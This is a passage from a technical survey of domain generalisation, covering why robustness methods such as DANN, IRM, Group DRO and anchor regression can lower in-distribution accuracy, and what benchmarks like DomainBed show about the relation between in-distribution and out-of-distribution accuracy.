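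Dropping an unstable feature therefore necessarily lowers ID accuracy only when the stable features leave some doubt about the label. This is probably usually the case with medical records or survey answers. If a method loses much ID accuracy on clear photographs of animals, the loss is more likely due to some other flaw in the method.

### Aligning domains with different label rates

If DANN, CORAL or MMD aligned a network's features completely, the network would have to predict "positive" equally often in every domain, so it would make errors whenever the true rate of positives differed between domains.

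Suppose 10% of examples are positive in one domain and 50% in another, and the model calls a share u of the examples positive in both. In a domain with label rate r, let FP and FN be the shares of all examples that are false positives and false negatives. Then u − r = FP − FN, so the error rate, FP + FN, is at least |u − r|. Adding the two domains gives

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; |u - 0.1| + |u - 0.5| \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

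Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model gives two groups of people positive predictions at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels.

The model can divide the 40 points in different ways. With u = 0.3, it can have a 20% error rate in each domain, so its accuracy is the same in both. With u = 0.1, it can make no errors in the first domain and be wrong on 40% of examples in the second. In both cases, its average accuracy over the two domains is at most 80%, even if an unaligned model would make no errors.

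When both domains are training domains, the entire drop is in ID accuracy. The argument sets no limit on accuracy in a third, unseen domain, but the network had to discard information about the label to align its features. In domain adaptation, where one of the two domains is new, the labels usually come only from the familiar one. Training then maintains accuracy on familiar data, and most of the 40 points are lost on the new domain.

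Real methods align features only partly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a bound that allows for this. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap:

$$d_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

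where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the label distributions of the two domains, and Z₁ and Z₂ for their feature distributions. Then

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_1,Y_2) - d_{JS}(Z_1,Z_2)\big)^2.$$

The bound assumes that there are two labels, that the input determines the label within each domain, and that the same classifier is used in both domains. It also assumes that the two domains' label distributions are at least as far apart as their feature distributions.

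For label rates of 10% and 50%, the distance between the label distributions is about 0.38, so with perfect alignment the bound is only 7 points, compared with 40 from the direct argument. The direct argument also covers partial alignment. If the predicted positive rates differ by up to δ, the errors add up to at least 0.4 − δ. When label rates differ, closer alignment raises both lower bounds on the summed errors. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features and minimise error on familiar data are fundamentally flawed in that situation.

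Equal label rates don't make alignment safe either. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, familiar inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is right in both domains. Moving the familiar inputs up by 1 and the new ones down by 1 aligns them perfectly between 0 and 1, but the familiar inputs are now positive above 0.5 and the new ones below 0.5. Any classifier applied after the shift that is right about a familiar input is wrong about the new input at the same point, so its error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, even though the bound is zero because the label rates are equal.

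Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label rates. In all four pairings they plot, accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the original collection kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern for domain adaptation. But the collections also differ in appearance, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from the difference in label rates.

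### Preparing for the worst case

In the earlier credit example, using a threshold that was safe for every possible label rate lowered accuracy on familiar borrowers by 8.3 points. DRO similarly trades accuracy on familiar data for protection against the worst case when it shifts weight towards the examples or domains with the highest loss. This is a poor trade when those examples have high loss because no model could get them right.

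Wrong labels show the problem. Suppose a random share η of the labels are wrong, and a model gives probability p to the true answer on every example. Ordinary training minimises its loss at p = 1 − η. CVaR, the form of DRO that caps each example's weight, puts the largest allowed weight on the wrong labels, because a good model has its highest loss there. With the cap set by α, they receive η/α of the total weight, and the best p falls to

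$$p = 1 - \eta/\alpha \quad \text{(or one half, if that is larger)}.$$

With α = 0.1 and 2% of labels wrong, the best p is 0.80, compared with 0.98 for ordinary training. With 5% wrong, it is 0.50. The model then minimises its worst-case loss by giving both answers equal probability, although it could have been right about every correctly labelled example. This calculation assumes that the network doesn't memorise the wrong labels. The effect is smaller when α is larger.

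Group DRO uses average losses, so scattered errors matter less. But a hospital with unusually noisy labels has a high loss under any model, so Group DRO concentrates on it and fits the other hospitals less well. As a remedy, Arjovsky and colleagues describe subtracting a baseline, such as the variance of y within the domain, from each domain's loss before taking the maximum.

They also prove a limit on this kind of training. Under some technical conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the training domains' losses. In every mixture of Coloured MNIST's training domains, the colour matches the label for 80% to 90% of images, so following the colour is always the most accurate rule. Group DRO therefore doesn't discourage the model from using colour, and it doesn't protect against the reversed domain.

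*Anchor regression* allows any compromise between average and worst-case performance. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an "anchor", a variable from outside the system that makes the data vary, such as the hospital a patient attends. Let r = y − xᵀb be the residual of a linear model with coefficients b, and let P_A r be the part of it that the anchor predicts. If the anchor is the hospital, P_A r is the average residual at each hospital. The method solves

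$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

An invented example shows the effect. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, and hospitals also differ in how strongly they treat everyone. Treatment strength is x = a + h, where h is the severity of a patient's illness, with mean 0 and variance 1. The hospital's policy, a, is −1 at one training hospital and +1 at the other. Side effects are y = x + h, and the model sees x but not h. For a model that predicts bx, the expected squared error at a hospital with policy a is

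$$(2-b)^2 + a^2(1-b)^2.$$

Anchor regression minimises (2−b)² + γ(1−b)², so b = (2+γ)/(1+γ). The table gives the resulting squared errors.

| γ | b | Familiar hospitals (a = ±1) | New hospital, a = 3 | New hospital, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
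| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Least squares uses strong treatment partly as a sign of severe illness. This reduces error at the familiar hospitals but increases it at a hospital that treats everyone strongly. As γ grows, the model stops using treatment this way, its error at the familiar hospitals doubles, and the differences in error between hospitals disappear.

Here, anchor regression minimises the error at a hospital where a² = γ, which is the largest error for any policy between −√γ and √γ. Setting γ = 9 therefore minimises the largest error for policies up to 3 in size. The resulting model beats least squares only where the policy exceeds about 1.5. At other hospitals it is less accurate than least squares, because it protects against larger shifts than they face. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the same criticism of exact invariance, which protects against arbitrarily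 large shifts that seldom occur in practice.

The link between the penalty and the worst case holds more generally for linear models. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains that the worst case covers shifts of limited size in directions the anchor already moves the data. If the two hospitals differ only in treatment policy, the guarantee doesn't extend to a hospital with different patients. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests choosing γ by leaving out one domain at a time and minimising the worst error on the omitted domains. This takes at least three domains, because omitting one of two leaves a single domain, in which the anchor doesn't vary.

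### Failing to fit the data

A heavy penalty can also keep a network from learning the task. Training accuracy then falls, and ID and OOD accuracy usually fall with it. OOD accuracy alone isn't enough to identify this problem, because a network that learned the wrong features may have the same score.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) separates the possibilities by measuring four error rates. It treats the last layer of the network as a classifier and the layers before it as a source of features.

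1. Measure the network's error rate on held-out examples from the training domains, E₀.
2. Keep the features, fit a new last layer to labelled examples from the new domain, and measure its error rate there, E₁.
3. Fit another last layer to the training domains and the new domain together, and measure its error rate on the new domain, E₂.
4. Measure the original network's error rate on the new domain, E₃.

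The OOD error rate then splits into four parts:

$$E_3 = \underbrace{E_0}_{\text{underfitting}} + \underbrace{(E_1 - E_0)}_{\text{poor features}} + \underbrace{(E_2 - E_1)}_{\text{misalignment}} + \underbrace{(E_3 - E_2)}_{\text{wrong classifier}}.$$

The "poor features" part is large if the features don't separate the labels in the new domain. The misalignment part is large if the features do separate them, but no single last layer works in all the domains. The final part is large if a last layer that works in all the domains exists, but training failed to find it.

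Suppose two hypothetical networks are both wrong on 30% of new examples. The first has error rates of 5%, 8%, 10% and 30%, so most of its error comes from the last layer, and training that layer better might reduce the error by up to 20 percentage points. The second has error rates of 28%, 29%, 30% and 30%. It does almost as badly on familiar data, and the obvious remedy is a lighter penalty.

E₀ is 100% minus ID accuracy, so it includes errors that no model could avoid. A model that reads every Coloured MNIST digit correctly still has an E₀ of 25%, even though it isn't underfitting. Comparing E₀ with its value under ordinary training, and checking accuracy on the training examples, is a more reliable way to diagnose underfitting than looking at E₀ alone.

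Galstyan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of coloured digits they had created, in which each of five domains has a different random colour for each of three digits. Most robustness methods fitted the training domains well and made the features of those domains indistinguishable from one another, but they usually misclassified more than 80% of the images in an unseen domain. Underfitting contributed almost nothing to that error.

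The exception was a penalty on the statistical dependence between features and domains (HSIC). As its weight approached 1, the error rate on new domains fell to 9%, the same as on training domains. Still larger weights caused underfitting, as the features collapsed and the training error rose. With a weight of 0.1, the error rate on the new domain stayed above 70% throughout training, but most of the error came from underfitting at the start and from the other three parts later.

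On the tumour data, by contrast, the largest part of the OOD error in networks that performed well came from poor features, which didn't separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospitals. After a network's features became more alike across domains, they were often worse for those hospitals, even with ordinary training. Galstyan and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other, and the amount of error due to poor features varied greatly between training runs.

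The diagnosis requires labels from the new domain, so it suits research better than deployment. It also assumes that label rates are the same in every domain. The fitted last layers only approximate the best possible ones. In one test, the estimate of E₂ for a fixed set of features was 12.3%, but an ordinary classifier trained on those features had an error rate of 9.7%.

A slightly worse fit can still be worth having. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that a model for new domains should be simpler than a model for new examples from familiar domains. For a loss between 0 and 1, n training domains and m examples in each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

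$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{train}} + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here L_new is the average loss over new domains and 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of the chosen kind can fit random labels. The terms containing only n shrink as the number of domains grows, regardless of how many examples each domain has. Li and colleagues conclude that models can overfit to the training domains themselves, and that users should choose the strength of regularisation by testing on entire domains left out of training.

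The bound is too loose to settle how much simplicity is best. With fewer than 17 training domains, its last term exceeds 1 at 90% confidence, which makes the bound uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that domains are random draws from a larger population. Nagarajan and colleagues object that this assumption is pointless in most practical settings, where the three or four training domains hardly represent any such population. The qualitative advice is still reasonable, and it implies that a mild penalty can raise OOD accuracy while slightly lowering ID accuracy, even if the penalty identifies no spurious feature.

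### When the penalty enforces the wrong invariance

In principle, IRM should discard only features whose relation to the label changes between domains, but it needs enough training domains to detect the change. Suppose Coloured MNIST had a second spurious feature, a border whose colour matches the label for 90% of images in the first training domain and 80% in the second, while the digit's colour matches for 80% in the first and 90% in the second. In both domains, the two features indicate the same label for 74% of images, and that label is correct for 97% of those images.

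A model could follow the two spurious features when they agree and use the digit's shape when they don't. It would be right 91.5% of the time in both training domains. Its predictions would also have the same relation to the label in both, so it would fully satisfy IRM's requirement. It would therefore score better on IRM's objective than a model that uses only shape and is right 75% of the time. In a test domain where each spurious feature matches only 10% of labels, the model that uses the spurious features would be right 14.5% of the time.

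Rosenfeld et al. (2021) proved that IRM can fail in this way in a linear setting when training domains do not outnumber spurious features. For linear data with d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent directions, the guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training domains, which is 12 for d = 20 and r = 10. In their experiments, though, two domains were often enough, and they suggest that in these problems only the causal features have a stable relation to the label.

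IRM's practical penalty is also hard to tune. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original Coloured MNIST result used a penalty weight of about 91,000 after a 190-step warm-up, and these settings came from a random search over 50 trials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRM failed on variants of the task, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape was not. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another coloured version of the digits, although removing the colour solved the problem completely.

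Even a penalty that works as designed can remove the wrong feature, because methods differ in what they require to stay constant. Two medical examples from earlier sections show this. In the first, a disease is more common among older patients, and hospitals differ in their mix of ages. In the second, a test is positive for 60% of sick patients and negative for 95% of healthy ones at every hospital, but hospitals differ in how many of their patients are sick.

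| What must be the same in every domain | Keeps age? | Keeps the test result? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the feature (DANN, CORAL, MMD) | No | No |
| Distribution of the feature for each label | No | Yes |
| Chance of each label given the feature (IRM) | Yes | No |

Both features are useful at every hospital, but no row keeps both. With disease rates of 10% and 30% at the two training hospitals, the test is right 88% of the time on average. A model that had to ignore the test could only call everyone healthy, and would be right 80% of the time. At a new hospital where half the patients are sick, ignoring the test would lower accuracy from 77.5% to 50%. Enforcing the wrong invariance thus lowers accuracy on both familiar and new data, even when optimisation succeeds.

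Behnam and Wang (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* and propose a method that chooses among the three requirements during training. They report that IRM's OOD accuracy on Coloured MNIST was 21.3%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training, and attribute IRM's lower accuracy to enforcing the wrong invariance.

The argument is sound, but that experiment supports it only weakly. Each figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of more than 11 points, so the difference of 5.9 points is smaller than its standard error of about 8. CIRCE, a method that enforces the invariance Behnam and Wang consider correct, had the lowest accuracy, 10.3%, which is about what a model gets by following the colour. In the original design of the task, enforcing either invariance also favours shape, because the mix of shapes for each label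 and the chance of each label given the shape are the same in every domain.

It is at least as plausible that the penalty was too light. Behnam and Wang list weights from 0.5 to 5, compared with about 91,000 in the original study, although differences in implementation could make the scales hard to compare. They chose the weight by accuracy on the test domain, which should have favoured the robustness methods. Their own method reached 45.2%, the best result in the comparison but below the 50% expected from random guessing. They don't report ID accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether IRM reduced it.

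### Telling the causes apart

Plotting ID accuracy against OOD accuracy as the penalty rises can distinguish many of these cases. The plot should start at a penalty of zero and include several training runs at each setting. The table lists the expected result and a further check for each cause.

| Cause | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up an unstable feature | Falls, then levels off | Rises if the feature misleads in the new domain | Train a model that never sees the feature |
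| Aligning different label rates | Falls | May rise or fall | Resample the training domains to equal label rates and see if the loss disappears |
| Preparing for the worst case | Average falls, but the worst training domain may improve | Rises only if the new domain resembles the cases given extra weight | Plot each training domain separately |
| Underfitting | Falls, along with accuracy on the training examples | Falls | Compare with smaller or briefly trained ordinary models |

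On Coloured MNIST, increasing the penalty would ideally move a network from 85% ID and 10% OOD accuracy to 75% on both as it stopped using colour. If the penalty kept rising until the network ignored the image, accuracy would fall to 50% on both. The gap is zero at both 75% and 50%, so a plot of the gap alone would not show this 25-point loss.

When both accuracies fall from the start, underfitting is the most likely cause, but enforcing the wrong invariance can produce the same pattern. Training accuracy does little to distinguish the two, since it falls in both cases. A more direct test is to remove the penalty and continue training only the last layer of the trained network. If accuracy recovers, the features still contained the information and the penalty had harmed the last layer. If it doesn't, the features have lost information, and the next step is to find out which inputs they no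 longer reflect.

The TableShift averages fit either explanation. Gardner and colleagues published only one selected setting per method and task, so their results don't show how accuracy changes as a method's setting varies. Selecting by ID accuracy, as they did, would also hide a worthwhile trade of ID accuracy for robustness. On Coloured MNIST, it would reject every model that relied less on colour and more on shape, because that change lowers ID accuracy. Holding out one of the two training domains for validation wouldn't help, since the colour still matches at least 80% of the labels there. Validation would favour the more robust model only in a domain where the colour matched fewer than 75% of the labels.

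## What do image, text and subgroup tests show?

In large comparisons on images and video, as on TableShift, well-tuned ordinary training usually comes close to specialised robustness methods in OOD accuracy, although some recent methods for video and sensor data do better. Most robustness methods were first developed for images, so their poor results on TableShift are probably not due only to a poor fit with tables. But the image and video comparisons mostly select models by ID accuracy, and on some datasets the models that are most accurate on new domains have lower ID accuracy than the models selected.

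### DomainBed and the tuned baseline

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed in 2020 because papers on domain generalisation had used different networks, data splits and tuning rules, which made their results hard to compare. The first release has nine training methods, including ordinary training, and seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and held-out domain. They ran the study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

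They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, which is its ID accuracy.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains with each training domain omitted in turn, picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrains on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation**, or the "oracle", picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark, because a real user wouldn't have those labels, but it gives an idea of how much the other two rules miss.

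The table gives average OOD accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain most of this improvement, and they note that some competing methods might improve as much with the same changes.

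Group DRO averaged 1.5 points below ordinary training, mostly because of DomainNet, the largest of the seven datasets, where it scored 33.7% against 41.2%. On the other six, it averaged 70.9% against 71.3%.

All of these figures are OOD accuracies. Two methods that both score 67% on new domains would look equally good in such a table even if one scored 95% on familiar data and the other 85%. That difference would matter to a hospital that treats both familiar and new kinds of patients. The summary tables show that the specialised methods brought little or no benefit on new domains, but they leave out accuracy on familiar ones, so a reader can't tell whether the methods lowered it, or calculate a shift gap or effective robustness.

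Choosing by ID accuracy can also hide a method's benefit. On Coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in training and badly in one test domain, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% under training-domain validation. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Some IRM settings in the search therefore produced a much more robust model, but choosing by ID accuracy did not select them. IRM's small lead over ordinary training in the oracle column depends entirely on this artificial dataset. On the other six, IRM averages 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%.

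The rule also affects ordinary training. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, using the oracle raised ordinary training's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. On the four other datasets of natural or drawn images, accuracy under the two rules differed by 1.4 points or less.

Some of DomainBed's new domains are also less new than they look, because all its networks except the small ones for the digit datasets start from weights trained on ImageNet. To test how much this matters, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared adjusting the whole network to the training domains with adjusting only the last layer, which depends almost entirely on the ImageNet features. Adjusting only the last layer gave higher accuracy on OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles (67.9% against 65.5%), but far lower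 accuracy on the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet (45.9% against 77.1%).

With weights pretrained on unlabeled images, the advantage of training only the last layer disappeared on OfficeHome (43.4%, against 57.3% for training the whole network). A method can therefore do well on some of these benchmarks just by changing the pretrained weights less than other methods do. Yu and colleagues reran ten methods under a stricter protocol, and the rankings changed.

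### Multimodal methods in 2026

The closest recent counterpart to DomainBed covers methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They selected settings by ID accuracy and averaged results over three random seeds. Unlike DomainBed's, their "oracle" is a model trained on data from the target domain.

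The table gives average OOD accuracy, in per cent, for training on all domains but one.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, new kitchen (video, sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon characters (video, sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at a new speed (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
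| Positive or negative opinion, new dataset (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. That describes the second and fourth rows well, and the lead of 2.0 points in the second is about as large as the variation between seeds. But it understates the gains of 5.1 and 8.3 points in the other two rows.

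Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates what a user could expect, because users don't know in advance which method will win. MBCD was the best on kitchen actions but the worst of all nine on motor faults. However, three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ordinary training in all ten of the benchmark's multi-source averages, which count each combination of inputs separately. MOOSA's average lead is 3.5 points.

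That lead is somewhat less convincing than it looks because eight of the ten averages come from two datasets. When Dong and colleagues replaced the networks for video and sound with transformers, MOOSA fell about a point behind ordinary training on both datasets, while JAT was level with it on one and 1.5 points ahead on the other. The published search also varies only settings specific to each method and lists none for ordinary training, so the baseline may have had less tuning.

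These methods also add ways of balancing and combining the inputs, which could make a model better on familiar data too. If so, the gains would reflect general improvement, with no trade-off. The main tables again give only OOD accuracy, so they don't show whether this happened, although Dong and colleagues report that a separate analysis of effective robustness supports their conclusions.

Comparing each method with a model trained on the target shows how much of its shortfall is a failure to transfer. In one of the three kitchens, the model trained on that kitchen scored only 60.2%, and MBCD scored 59.4% without training on it, so a robustness method had almost nothing left to recover. On the cartoon clips, by contrast, the target-trained model scored 88.5% and no other method exceeded 56%.

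Adding training domains helped more than changing the method. Ordinary training gained 8.5 points on kitchen actions with data from two kitchens instead of one, and 27.3 points on motor faults with data from three speeds instead of one. Some of this gain must come from having more examples, since Dong and colleagues didn't hold the training set's size fixed. Still, if a hospital can get labelled data from a second source, doing so is probably a better use of effort than trying specialised methods.

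A gain on one kind of shift doesn't necessarily extend to another. On the human, animal and cartoon clips, the SimMMDG method scored 1.9 points higher than ordinary training. After Dong and colleagues blurred the test videos, it scored 2.2 points lower.

### When the best OOD model has lower ID accuracy

DomainBed and its multimodal successor use ID accuracy to choose models. If the models that do best on new data have lower ID accuracy, this procedure can't select them. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such models, starting with the tumour data.

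As earlier sections described, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy on these data can have very different OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues examined the variation within each network instead of pooling all the networks:

1. Take ten networks that differ only in the random seed of their original training, and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Retrain the last layer of each network with ten further seeds, and save it after each of ten passes through the data. This gives 1,000 ordinary models.
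3. Repeat the retraining with 24 last layers at a time and an extra penalty that makes them differ from one another. This gives another 24,000 models.

Let h be the frozen network's features for an image and g_i the highest output of the i-th last layer. The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

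Each gradient shows which features a last layer responds to. The penalty is high when two layers respond to the same features, so training pushes the layers towards different features. Teney and colleagues chose the penalty weight, λ = 10, because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

For the ordinary models in most of the ten networks, ID accuracy rose slightly and OOD accuracy fell as retraining went on. The diverse models extended this faint pattern and made it obvious. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell as ID accuracy continued to rise.

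A small linear example reproduces this shape. Teney and colleagues prove a general version, in which adding a spurious feature to a linear model lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error, provided that the feature changes enough between domains. Suppose the target is y = u + e, where u is a stable feature and e is random with variance 1. A second feature, z, equals y plus noise of variance v. In training v is 0.25, so z is an excellent guide to y, but v is larger in new domains. A model that predicts (1 − w)u + wz has an expected squared error of

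$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 v.$$

| Weight on z (w) | ID error (v = 0.25) | Mild shift (v = 0.5) | Severe shift (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Ordinary training produces w = 0.8, which has the lowest ID error. Under the severe shift, OOD error is lowest at w = 0.2. Increasing w to 0.2 lowers both errors, but increasing it further lowers ID error and raises OOD error. Choosing among these five models by ID error therefore selects the worst one for the severe shift. Under the mild shift, both errors fall as w increases until near the end of the range, where the trade-off appears.

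Teney and colleagues then looked at five more datasets. They used up to five common training methods, including class balancing and Mixup but not the diversity penalty. They ran each method with ten seeds and recorded both scores after every pass through the data.

| Data | What differs in the new data | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers, 172 subjects | Time period | Clear trade-off, within and between methods |
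| Waterbirds, two classes of bird on two kinds of background | Link between bird and background | Inverse |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Score is for the worst group | Trade-off when the whole network is trained, almost none for the last layer alone |
| Yearbook portraits, male or female | Time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmission | Time period | Mostly positive |

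They count the first four as showing inverse patterns "to different extent". The evidence is weaker for the yearbook data than for the others, because a small trade-off can arise by chance. Both scores fluctuate from one pass to the next, so the pass with the highest OOD score will rarely be the one with the highest ID score, even if the underlying accuracies rise together. Scores on the abstracts and Waterbirds vary too widely for chance fluctuation to be the main explanation.

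Teney and colleagues attribute the absence of downward patterns in earlier work to how researchers chose their models. Most studies trained each model for a fixed time, or kept only the version with the highest ID accuracy, and then varied the network's design, which often changes its behaviour less than expected. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary tumour models from the final pass and plotted all ten networks together, the downward patterns vanished. The points instead formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as a large earlier study had found. Another benchmark reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but its methods all reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, a range too narrow to show much correlation.

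The TableShift results, as noted earlier, have the same limitation, because Gardner and colleagues also selected settings by ID accuracy.

A better approach can improve both ID and OOD accuracy. On the tumour data, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues obtained, so the trade-off they found is specific to a particular network and way of training it. A user needs some labelled data from the new domain to find where OOD accuracy peaks, because ID accuracy alone doesn't show when that point has passed. Teney and colleagues say it's difficult to estimate how common such trade-offs are.

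### Memorised label noise

Wrong labels can also produce an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on versions of Coloured MNIST with different shares of wrong labels. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. The OOD test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

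For a more realistic test, Sanyal and colleagues used satellite images from a dataset in which the region of the world is a spurious clue to what an image shows. They trained more than 400 networks of various designs and widths, and compared three conditions:

| Training labels | Fitted exactly? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
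| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The spurious clue was present in all three conditions, so it can't reverse the relation by itself. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the reversal doesn't happen without it. On these datasets, the reversal seems to require the spurious clue, label errors, and training that continues until the network has memorised those errors.

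Their explanation involves nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the correct label. Suppose a satellite image of an airport is mislabelled "farm". The features that normally indicate an airport can't help a network fit that label, so it has to rely on incidental details of the image. Memorising many such images leaves the network with many small weights on irrelevant features. The effects of these weights largely cancel out on familiar data, but they can add up in a new domain, where many of the features may shift together.

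Sanyal and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier that answers "positive" when its score is above zero. Suppose that it uses n nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size, and that the new domain moves these features against the classifier by at least γ on average, weighted by the size of the weights. Let C be the highest score of any example and σ a measure of how much the shift varies. If C is no more than nτγ, the chance that a given positive answer flips to negative is at least

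$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right).$$

With weights of 0.1, an average movement of 0.5, σ = 1 and a highest score of 1, the bound guarantees that at least 12% of positive answers flip when there are 25 nuisance features. This minimum rises to 89% with 50 features and to more than 99.9% with 100. Each weight is the same size in all three cases, so the increase comes from the number of features.

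The result covers one direction of error. A shift that pushes positive answers towards "negative" also pushes negative answers further that way, so any that were correct stay correct. The theorem alone does not establish a negative correlation, which also requires the models with higher ID accuracy to have more nuisance weight. This happened in a simulation, where adding training data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

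In the satellite experiment, Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with a probability of one half, which is extreme. Most curated datasets probably have far fewer errors, and the Coloured MNIST results suggest that the relation stays positive when errors are rare. Where labels are poor, stopping training earlier or regularising more strongly may be a simple precaution. As the third row of the table shows, this kept the relation positive without any special robustness method.

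### Why so many natural shifts show a positive relation

On many natural shifts, however, ID and OOD accuracy rise together, often along a nearly straight line. Teney and colleagues don't dispute those measurements. They cite Mania and Sra (2020), who suggest that a line appears when examples are about as likely in the new data as in the old, and when a more accurate model rarely fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right. Both conditions are plausible for a mild shift, such as a second collection of photographs made in the same way as the first.

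Teney and colleagues arrange the possible patterns by the size of the shift. When the shift is small, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. As shifts get larger, more features become unreliable, and the relation weakens or reverses. At the extreme, nothing the model has learned carries over, and OOD accuracy is low whatever the ID accuracy. They call this ordering informal, and size alone can't fully determine the pattern, because a large change in features that no model uses wouldn't affect the relation.

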